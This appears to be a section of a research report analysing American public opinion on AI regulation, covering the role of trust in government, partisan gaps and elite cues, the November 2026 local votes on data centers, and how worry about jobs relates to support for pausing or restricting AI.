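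#### When a rule that mostly fails is still worth having

The inequality shows why distrust may have so little effect on support. Someone who expects a pause to remove only 10% of the danger, because officials will enforce it badly, should still accept it if its downsides are less than a tenth of the expected harm. If AI seems very dangerous and the question mentions no downsides, almost any value of r is enough to justify support. In Bullock and colleagues' full equations, the coefficient on perceived risk is about three times as large as the one on trust in government when predicting support for slowing down AI, and about five times as large when predicting support for bans.

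On this reasoning, trust should matter more when a measure burdens people personally. A person might support a poorly enforced pause that doesn't affect them, but oppose it if it meant paying higher taxes or waiting longer for a medical treatment. Bullock and colleagues cite research on environmental policy in which people who trusted their government were more willing to support taxes and regulations that burdened them. None of the AI surveys described here both specified a personal burden and measured trust.

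Trust may also matter less for a ban than for a license. Under licensing, officials have to judge whether each model is safe, and they could use that discretion to favor politically connected companies. A flat ban leaves them fewer decisions to make, so a distrustful person might prefer it even though it is harsher. Consistent with this, the coefficients on government trust are slightly smaller for bans than for slowing down, but the gap is only 0.03 or 0.04 and neither measure mentions a license. A better test would randomly assign people to read about a license or a ban, and randomly name the enforcer as a federal agency, a court or an international body. If distrust lowers support for the license much more than for the ban, some people may be choosing the harshest measure because they don't trust anyone to administer a milder one.

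## Party and political leaders

The people who enforce AI rules usually answer to a political party, so public trust in them shifts with elections. After Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Republicans gained some. Support for most specific coercive rules on AI developers has not split the same way, although the parties disagree far more on some questions than on others.

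### Where the parties agree and where they differ

The June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute has the most detailed party figures. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* adds the party split on one more question from that survey. Three other polls cover topics the institute did not ask about or asked about differently. Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress results on the Sanders–Casar proposal, and Balara reported the Fox News poll from May 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC in late September 2026.

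The table starts with the questions on which Republicans scored highest relative to Democrats.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | R +11 | AI Policy Institute |
| National security tests for the most capable models | 56% | 65% | R +9 | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% | R +2 | AI Policy Institute |
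| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | D +1 | AI Policy Institute |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | D +5 | AI Policy Institute |
| Guardrails, not "no regulation" | 82% | 77% | D +5 | AI Policy Institute |
| The Sanders–Casar pause and ban | 72% | 63% | D +9 | Common Dreams |
| Formal review, not a "light touch" | 76% | 64% | D +12 | Star-Telegram |
| Coordinating AI rules with other countries, not acting alone | about 60% | about 40% | D +20 | Balara |
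| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | D +22 | Labow |

Most of the gaps between Democrats and Republicans in the institute's survey are too small to distinguish from sampling error, which is about 10 points for a difference between the parties. The gap on export controls is just large enough, but the institute compared the parties on more than a dozen items, so even one gap of that size could be due to chance. The gap is wider on local data centers, which 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would refuse to have if no AI rules applied to them, although the institute calls the export control gap the widest in the study.

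Republicans may favor export controls more because they see them as national security policy, but Democrats were about as likely as Republicans to support keeping AI from US adversaries (77% and 74%).

#### How a rival option opens a gap

The parties were two points apart when the institute asked about formal review on its own, and 12 points apart when it paired a review like the one for new drugs with a light-touch approach. The 68% total that the Star-Telegram reports matches the second question. Republican support was nearly the same on both questions, but Democratic support was much higher on the second. The phrase "light touch" may have reminded Democrats of a Republican approach to regulation that they dislike.

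Support for international cooperation shows a similar pattern. When the institute asked about coordinating with allies on AI standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favor. When Fox News offered acting independently as the alternative, the gap between the parties was about 20 points. The polls also differed in other ways. For example, Fox News asked about "other countries" and not only allies.

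Few people in either party want no regulation at all, so offering that as the alternative does not divide the parties. They seem to divide when the alternative involves an older dispute between them, such as how much to regulate business or how far to rely on other countries. A survey question about a single proposal can therefore make the parties look closer than they would be in a debate between two bills.

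#### Ideology and the pace of development

For *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 policy proposals in March 2025. Across all the proposals, 80% of answers from liberal-leaning respondents were supportive, compared with 67% of those from conservative-leaning respondents.

Seventeen of the proposals had majority support. Labeling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%, and slowing the overall pace of AI development had the least, at 38%. The latter is far below the 64% to 67% who supported a pause in other surveys the same year. Respondents may have seen less need for a general slowdown because they could endorse 17 more specific remedies. The sample was also small and came from three states that usually vote Democratic, so its conservatives may differ from those elsewhere.

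In another 2025 poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The pollsters concluded that party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, age, income and other traits. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so the result shows only that party helps little in predicting support once ideology is known. Politicians deciding how to vote would still face a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

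### The party in power

The widest gap in the table is on the present speed of AI development, which voters may see as a result of Trump's policies. Democrats can express dislike of the administration by saying that AI development is too fast, just as they could by telling the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. This is harder to do when answering questions about an off switch.

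Attitudes toward AI itself also seem to follow the party in power. In 2019, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The project suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power their party has. The timing fits that explanation, but a single change of government is not enough evidence to rule out others, such as technology executives' growing closeness to Trump.

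Views of AI companies have also split by party. Republicans and Democrats rated them about the same in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive (The Washington Times, 2026). A partisan gap in worry about AI may be starting to open too. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a year later, 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats were. The two pollsters used different samples and questions, so this is only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

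A Vanderbilt University poll from early 2026 found that more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). This result is an exception to the picture of Democrats as the party of AI regulation. Republicans may be more comfortable with regulation when their own party would write it.

Experiments on another kind of coercion suggest that people judge a rule by who imposes it. *Concede or Resist?* tested how more than 1,000 local officials reacted when a state government overrode local authority. The officials were much more opposed, and more willing to resist by suing or refusing to comply, when the other party controlled the state. If voters react the same way, an AI licensing agency could lose one party's support and gain the other's whenever the presidency changes parties.

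### What officials think

Politicians usually know their party's positions better than voters do, so a partisan split among officials can be an early sign of one among the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to wide public attention.

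| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

The party gap halved, from 32 points to 16. It would have widened if attention alone polarized an issue. Still, the two parties' increases did not differ statistically significantly, so Hatz and colleagues provide much better evidence that support rose than that the parties converged.

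Democrats also had less room to rise, which makes the convergence look larger in percentage points than in odds. The odds that an official favored regulation became 2.8 times as high among Republicans, rising from 43:57 to 68:32, and 1.75 times as high among Democrats. The question was also about regulation in general, so a Republican official who favored it could want rules on police use of facial recognition and still oppose a license for training large models.

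State legislatures offer a clearer explanation of how a party split might develop. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties in those years and identified four things that can end it:

- the parties define the problem differently, for example as discrimination or as competition with China
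- a bill uses a policy tool that one party dislikes
- groups allied with one party become prominent supporters or opponents
- lawmakers handle AI as part of a subject that already divides the parties, such as policing

AI bills initially avoided many of these triggers. Their sponsors could attach them to a less divisive subject, and academics, whom both parties found credible, often spoke in support. Cooperation became harder as lobbying became better organized and bills moved from studying AI to regulating it.

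That matters for this report because pauses and licenses are much stronger measures than study commissions. However, the evidence on the early period may exaggerate how much the parties agreed. Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law, and a bill that split the parties would have been less likely to pass. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators they contacted answered the survey, though the respondents resembled legislators overall on the traits the researchers could check.

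### Leaders who disagree within their own parties

An elite cue is a party or leader's position that supporters use as a guide to their own. Cues divide the public only if leaders of the two parties take clearly different positions, voters hear about them, and voters care more about following their party than about their other views of the policy. Most people know little about AI regulation, which should make cues more useful to them, but neither party has sent consistent cues so far.

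In September 2026, after AI industry leaders called for a slowdown, Trump said that the dire warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He opposes a slowdown on the grounds that China could gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). That argument could appeal to his voters, who were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries in a Politico poll (described in Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

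Other prominent conservatives want a ban. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the commentator Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, also signed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. A Republican who looks to conservatives for guidance can therefore find support for either side.

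Democratic leaders have been even less clear. Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced AI, but leading contenders for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination avoided taking a position, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Few voters trust one party more than the other on AI, as one would expect when each party's leaders disagree among themselves.

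#### When the White House did take a side

The White House has openly supported federal preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI. But in late 2025, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that campaigned against preemption, found that 43% of Trump voters opposed it, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure (Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*). Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% opposed it and 14% supported it.

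Trump then signed an executive order in December calling for a single, light national framework. Six months later, Republicans had not rallied behind him. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 20% of them wanted to bar states from regulating AI, compared with 16% of Democrats. The two questions can't be compared directly, however, because the institute also offered the option of letting states regulate until Congress acts, which was the most popular answer in both parties.

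Cues on AI may look weak here because many Republicans didn't know the president's position. Nearly a third of Trump voters were unsure about the policy. Trump voters were also 27 points less likely than Harris voters to oppose preemption, so the cue may have influenced those who heard it. But the two groups may have already differed, and we can't tell from a single poll how much of the gap came from the cue.

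### What experiments show about cues

No published experiment appears to have tested how a party's or leader's endorsement affects support for a pause, ban or license for advanced AI. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask random groups about the same pause, telling some that Trump opposes it, others that Bannon supports it, and one group nothing about leaders.

Several studies have tested closely related questions. In the experiment on deceptive campaigning described earlier, Jungherr and colleagues told people which party's candidates had misused AI, to see whether supporters would excuse their own side. The researchers did not say which party supported the proposed halt to AI.

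In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations about AI from well-known people with the names removed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI builders need moral judgment, and 44% agreed with Senator Hawley that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with the statements favoring rapid AI development, which came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser (35%), and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%). These figures measure agreement with the messages alone. To measure the effect of the names as cues, the study would also have needed a second random group that saw the same quotations with the names attached.

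*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registered an experiment with 600 to 800 participants. It asks some people to think about their economic identity and others about their cultural identity before they answer questions on AI policy. The experiment may show whether group loyalty shapes opinion on AI, but it does not use party labels. With that many participants, it can reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the randomly assigned groups. A difference in how the exercise affects people with different identities would have to be about twice as large to be detected reliably.

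In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied what people were told about the parties' positions on an imaginary US free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If people respond the same way to AI policy, Trump's opposition and Sanders's sponsorship could each lower Republican support for the same bill. The size of the effect may differ for AI, because voters have heard the parties argue about trade for decades and may have stronger expectations about where each party stands on it.

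### Consensus, or an issue the parties have not sorted

Today's small gaps between Democrats and Republicans could reflect real agreement. Fear of losing control of AI and distrust of large technology companies both fit with conservative and progressive views. In a 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, majorities in both parties still supported AI regulation after reading arguments for and against it. About two weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly.

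The gaps could also be small because most voters have not yet learned their party's position. The arguments in the 2025 survey came without party labels, so the survey tested whether reasons could persuade people, not whether people would follow a leader. Beliefs about AI's economic effects may already provide a basis for a partisan split. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which these beliefs were correlated with existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat were more likely to favor heavy regulation or bans. The team collected the answers in November 2023, according to Caltech, well before Congress was debating a pause.

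Agreement between the parties is probably most solid on testing and human control, where the gaps are consistently small and politicians from both parties have sponsored bills. It looks less secure on a pause or ban, which the president opposes, although 63% of Republican voters told Data for Progress they would support one. That poll took place a few days before Trump's remarks and may not have named the bill's sponsors, so Republicans may have judged the idea without knowing that the sponsor they like least was behind it.

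Republican support for the Sanders–Casar proposal is 63%, and it would fall below half if a cue led about one in five of those supporters to switch sides. The national majority is much safer. If Republicans are a third of voters and everyone else's opinion stays the same, Republican support would have to drop to about 9% before overall support fell from 68% to 50%. But most bills need votes from both parties to get through the Senate, so a cue that moved only Republicans could stop a pause in Congress while most of the public still supported it.

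## Present harms and local data centers

Party leaders have sent few consistent messages about superintelligence, but voters encounter AI through fake videos, hiring software and plans for local data centers. These present harms could either raise or lower support for measures against future dangers.

The distraction hypothesis is that people have a limited amount of concern, so someone busy fighting a data center worries less about AI escaping human control and is less interested in a pause. The addition hypothesis is that each harm makes people warier of AI as a whole, so someone who dislikes what AI is doing to their town or their children will more easily believe that it could do something much worse. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the addition hypothesis and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction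 are false.

### Extinction headlines and present concerns

Critics worried about distraction mostly say that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, rather than the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments on the survey website Prolific in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

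The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The last two ratings correspond to p and H in the inequality p × H × r > C. The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines.

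| Belief | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
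| Immediate harm is likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | No |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

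As expected, the extinction headlines raised beliefs about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, including the only one that remains statistically significant after the correction. This is weak evidence that the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms, and fairly good evidence that they didn't distract people from those harms.

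The exception is the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The June experiment is better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The 95% confidence interval for the same effect in June, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely.

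In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

However, participants read only five headlines and answered right afterward. Critics who talk about distraction often worry about years of news coverage and how lawmakers spend their time, which no experiment of this kind can test. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policies, but the main article reports effects only on beliefs about harm.

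### The reverse test is missing

Support for a pause on advanced AI depends more on the reverse effect, how present harms change people's views of future dangers. Data from the Zurich experiments could be used to measure this effect, since one group read only about immediate harms. A chart in the article shows how that group rated existential risks, but Hoes and Gilardi don't estimate the effect. They have published their data, so another researcher could calculate it quickly, but no study seems to have reported a test of this effect.

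The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, in which reading about deceptive election campaigns raised agreement with an immediate halt to powerful AI by nine points. Deceptive campaigning is a present harm and a halt is among the harshest measures, so this result suggests that concern about present harms adds to support for harsh measures. But the people who changed their answers may have wanted to stop the deception itself, without becoming more worried about future AI. They could drop their support for a halt if a narrower law against fake recordings were proposed.

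Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced lasting mobilization, and that concern grows when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. But their ranking of messages did not measure support for a pause or any other policy.

### Human control and jobs in the same poll

Surveys that ask about both kinds of concern find that most people have both. The Associated Press and NORC drew respondents for their September 2026 poll from a probability panel, so its sample is one of the better ones available. Labow reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers.

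If both shares are close to 80%, at least 60% of adults gave both answers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed for its story in Fortune, may have been one of them. He brought up *The Terminator* after naming job losses, including his own, as his main concern.

The addition hypothesis predicts this overlap, but the overlap can't rule out distraction, because respondents could call as many things important as they liked. Still, only about half said that promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, so the 80% isn't just a habit of agreeing. A proper test would give people a fixed budget of money or votes in Congress and see whether those who care most about jobs allocate less of it to human control.

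Wanting human control is also different from wanting a slowdown. Since 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and about 80% wanted human control to be a priority, at least 16% wanted control but didn't say the pace was too fast. That is nearly half of the 36% who didn't say it was too fast. Some of these people might accept compulsory testing but reject a pause.

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control and workers, but Democrats were more likely to want it to prioritize minimizing environmental harm. Data centers have mostly not divided the parties in local votes, even though they use a great deal of power and water.

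### The votes of November 3

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI, so a law that blocks them restricts compute even if its supporters have other aims. It is an unusual compute restriction because a company that one town turns away can try the next county, and because the same buildings also run ordinary internet services such as streaming and social media. Where the new bans have a threshold, they also mostly set it in megawatts of electricity, while AI safety bills use computing operations.

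On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, as Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures, of which 46 went against data centers. Lundry is a pollster who tracked the results on election night, and his is the most detailed account:

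| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on wanting data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
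| Conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Across all 47 measures, 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes favored restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn four rezonings for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

The only place where voters rejected a restriction was Harwood, North Dakota, and that result is weak evidence of support for data centers. The measure, which failed by 325 votes to 105, would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large projects in general. It would not have affected the data center that the city council had already cleared the way for. The mayor, who opposed the measure, also disputes that the vote was a referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

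Lundry argues that the words on the ballot mattered, but the term "data center" probably made little difference. Support for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the term and 64% in the nine that did not. But those nine include all five rules on procedure. Voters were unenthusiastic about those rules, which averaged 51%. The other four measures must have averaged about 80%, slightly more than the measures that named data centers.

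In national polls on AI, harsher measures get about ten points less support than milder ones. In these local votes, complete bans did better than bans with a size threshold. Different towns voted on different measures, so this comparison is weak evidence of how one electorate would choose between them. The results do show that many voters will back a complete ban in an actual vote and not only in a survey, though ten of the votes were advisory.

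The towns that voted on data centers don't appear unusually hostile to them. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, according to Lundry. The local results alone could overstate national opposition, because residents who already opposed data centers put many of these questions on the ballot. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half began as citizen initiatives.

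### The reasons people give

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. In April, it asked opponents to explain why in their own words (Gallup, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Only 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI (The Washington Times, 2026), which is about one in ten American adults.

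A late October TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters found similar results with a different list. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for the survey and would benefit from a finding that people are more concerned about their bills than about AI. But Gallup has no such interest, and its figure for AI is almost the same.

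People can be wrong about their own motives, so their stated reasons are worth checking against their other answers. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) summarizes one such check, by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, who used a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Respondents predicted how a large data center nearby would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Those who expected it to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected it to raise them. When Ansolabehere held the other predictions constant, the estimated link was about half as strong. Predicted effects on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other prediction.

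This suggests that cheaper power would win over fewer opponents than the talk about bills implies. The quality-of-life result is harder to interpret because "Would this make life here worse?" is close to asking "Do you want this here?", so answers to the two are almost certain to be strongly linked. The survey also did not measure how dangerous people think AI is, so its analysis could not have detected whether that concern motivates opposition.

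Opinion was much milder at the time. On Ansolabehere's scale, where 0 is strong opposition and 1 is strong support, data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). An earlier Politico poll, described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, found many Americans willing to accept a local data center even if it raised their electricity bills a little. Their views shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to Donald Trump. Partisan cues may therefore affect opinion on data centers, though they have so far had little effect on opinion about AI rules.

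In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey about five possible effects of data centers, about one in five respondents or more were unsure about each. On energy costs, 38% thought data centers had a mostly bad effect and 6% a mostly good one. On local jobs, 25% thought the effect was mostly good and 15% mostly bad.

Another motive is frustration with the politicians who make the decisions. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said voters understood that officials who close schools for lack of money are giving billions to data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Someone with this grievance might welcome a federal AI regulator that stands up to large companies, or might see it as one more distant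 authority.

### How much of the opposition is about AI?

Someone who opposes data centers because AI is dangerous should object to a distant one as much as to one next door, since a model trained in Texas can do harm in New Jersey. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least 25 points of the local opposition therefore come from people who don't object to data centers in general. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports a smaller gap in a June 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov, in which 60% opposed a data center in their community and 48% thought new ones were bad for the country.

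The 40% and 48% figures are upper limits on the share of opposition that fear of AI could explain, because they will include people who are thinking about national power prices or the climate. Gallup's one in ten is closer to a lower limit, because people tend to answer an open question with the first reason that comes to mind, and someone who mentions water may also fear superintelligence.

Many of Trump's most loyal supporters want AI development to continue but wouldn't support a data center near their home. CNBC asked people in October whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, or pause. Among those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, about 55% wanted development to continue and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% of the same group would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it (Political Wire's *Trump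 AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)). At least a quarter of the group therefore wants development to continue but wouldn't support a data center nearby. Opposition to local data centers can also grow without a rise in demand for AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months of 2026, while demand for regulation held steady.

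One result suggests that concern about AI contributes more to opposition than people's stated reasons imply. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for refusing a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could instead choose one with AI guardrails, which would not affect bills or noise. Either some opponents were worried about AI, or any promise of rules reassured them.

The midterm results can't show whether voters were worried about dangerous AI or about everyday costs. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. The NBC exit poll asked about "AI and data centers" together, so voters worried about rogue AI and voters worried about power bills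 would have given the same answer.

Such questions also make an issue look more important than it is. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. Both commentators agree electricity prices are the main worry about data centers.

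#### Polls on halting construction everywhere

A national halt would restrict AI much more than local bans, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. In a Morning Consult poll that Draeger describes, 45% said the United States should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, and 38% preferred to keep building and increase the electricity supply. Trapnell reports that in Ohio, which had 21 of the local measures, 71% of respondents to an October poll by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on new construction.

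The Morning Consult question gave electricity as the reason for stopping, so its 45% is almost no evidence about attitudes to dangerous AI. The best evidence on that is still the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, in which a global ban on the largest AI data centers was about as popular as a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Many Americans therefore accept limits on data centers when the stated reason is either AI or electricity. No poll cited here measures how many would accept them for both reasons, or would still accept them if one of the reasons no longer applied.

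In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House pledge to build their own energy infrastructure so that households don't pay for it. If the companies keep the pledge, a moratorium like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would lose the support of some voters who care about their energy bills. Those voters also have little reason to object if the company their town turned away trains the same model in another state.

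## Job losses and the sharing of gains and costs

Workers who fear for their jobs might want national limits on AI, because a town can refuse a data center but can't vote to keep AI out of local offices and warehouses.

People have different economic worries about AI, and these may lead them to support different policies. A graphic designer may fear for her own job. A retired teacher may think AI will enrich a few investors and leave everyone else behind. Either could still oppose a pause if they thought the wrong people would bear its costs.

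In the inequality p × H × r > C, fear of losing one's job raises the expected harm, p × H. The belief that a few people will take the gains lowers C, because someone who expects no gains from AI gives up nothing if its development stops. The inequality compares only totals and leaves out fairness, but a person may reject a rule whose benefits exceed its costs if other people would avoid those costs.

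### Worry about one's own job

Americans are much more likely to think AI will reduce job opportunities in general than to worry about losing their own job to it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In April 2025, the figures were 56% and 21%.

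Demand for regulation rose less. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI went from 69% to 74%, a change about as large as the sampling error when comparing two such polls. If employed people are as likely as everyone else to want more regulation, at least 44% of employed people want it and are not concerned about their own job.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from about the same time, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Quinnipiac's figure was 30%, and part of the difference is probably because Annenberg's question also mentioned shorter hours. Half of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. Democrats were also the most likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Republicans were the least likely.

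General pessimism about AI could explain that pattern by affecting both answers. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. A better test would compare worried and unworried workers within each party.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between occupation and support for regulation in the seven countries it covered. This is unsurprising, since similar shares of white-collar (71%) and blue-collar (73%) workers in the Quinnipiac poll expected fewer jobs.

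### Workers who wanted technology to slow down

Some of the best evidence that people who worry about jobs are more likely to support restriction comes from Spain. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,100 people in the workforce in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The survey asked a random third of them whether technological change would be good or bad for their own job prospects. About 53% expected it to be good and 19% bad. The survey also asked everyone whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technologies in workplaces.

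The most worried workers scored 0.28 higher than the least worried on a 0-to-1 scale of support for slowing down, after adjusting for age, education, income, occupation and other traits. They were no more supportive of higher unemployment benefits or social spending, so they seemed to want less change rather than compensation for it.

Gallego and colleagues call the difference 28 percentage points, but it is a difference of 0.28 on a scale with five answers, each a quarter of a point apart. That is little more than one step, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither accelerate nor slow down", and doesn't mean that 28 more workers in every 100 wanted a slowdown. In the group that answered no questions about technology or other threats to jobs beforehand, 66% wanted faster adoption and fewer than 5% wanted it slower. Many worried workers may have been less enthusiastic about technology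 without wanting the government to restrain it.

Workers' actual exposure to automation mattered less than their worry. The researchers scored each job by how often it involved tasks that machines are unlikely to take over. Workers in the most exposed jobs scored about 0.10 higher on support for slowing down than those in the least exposed jobs. When the researchers accounted for worry, that difference halved and was no longer statistically significant.

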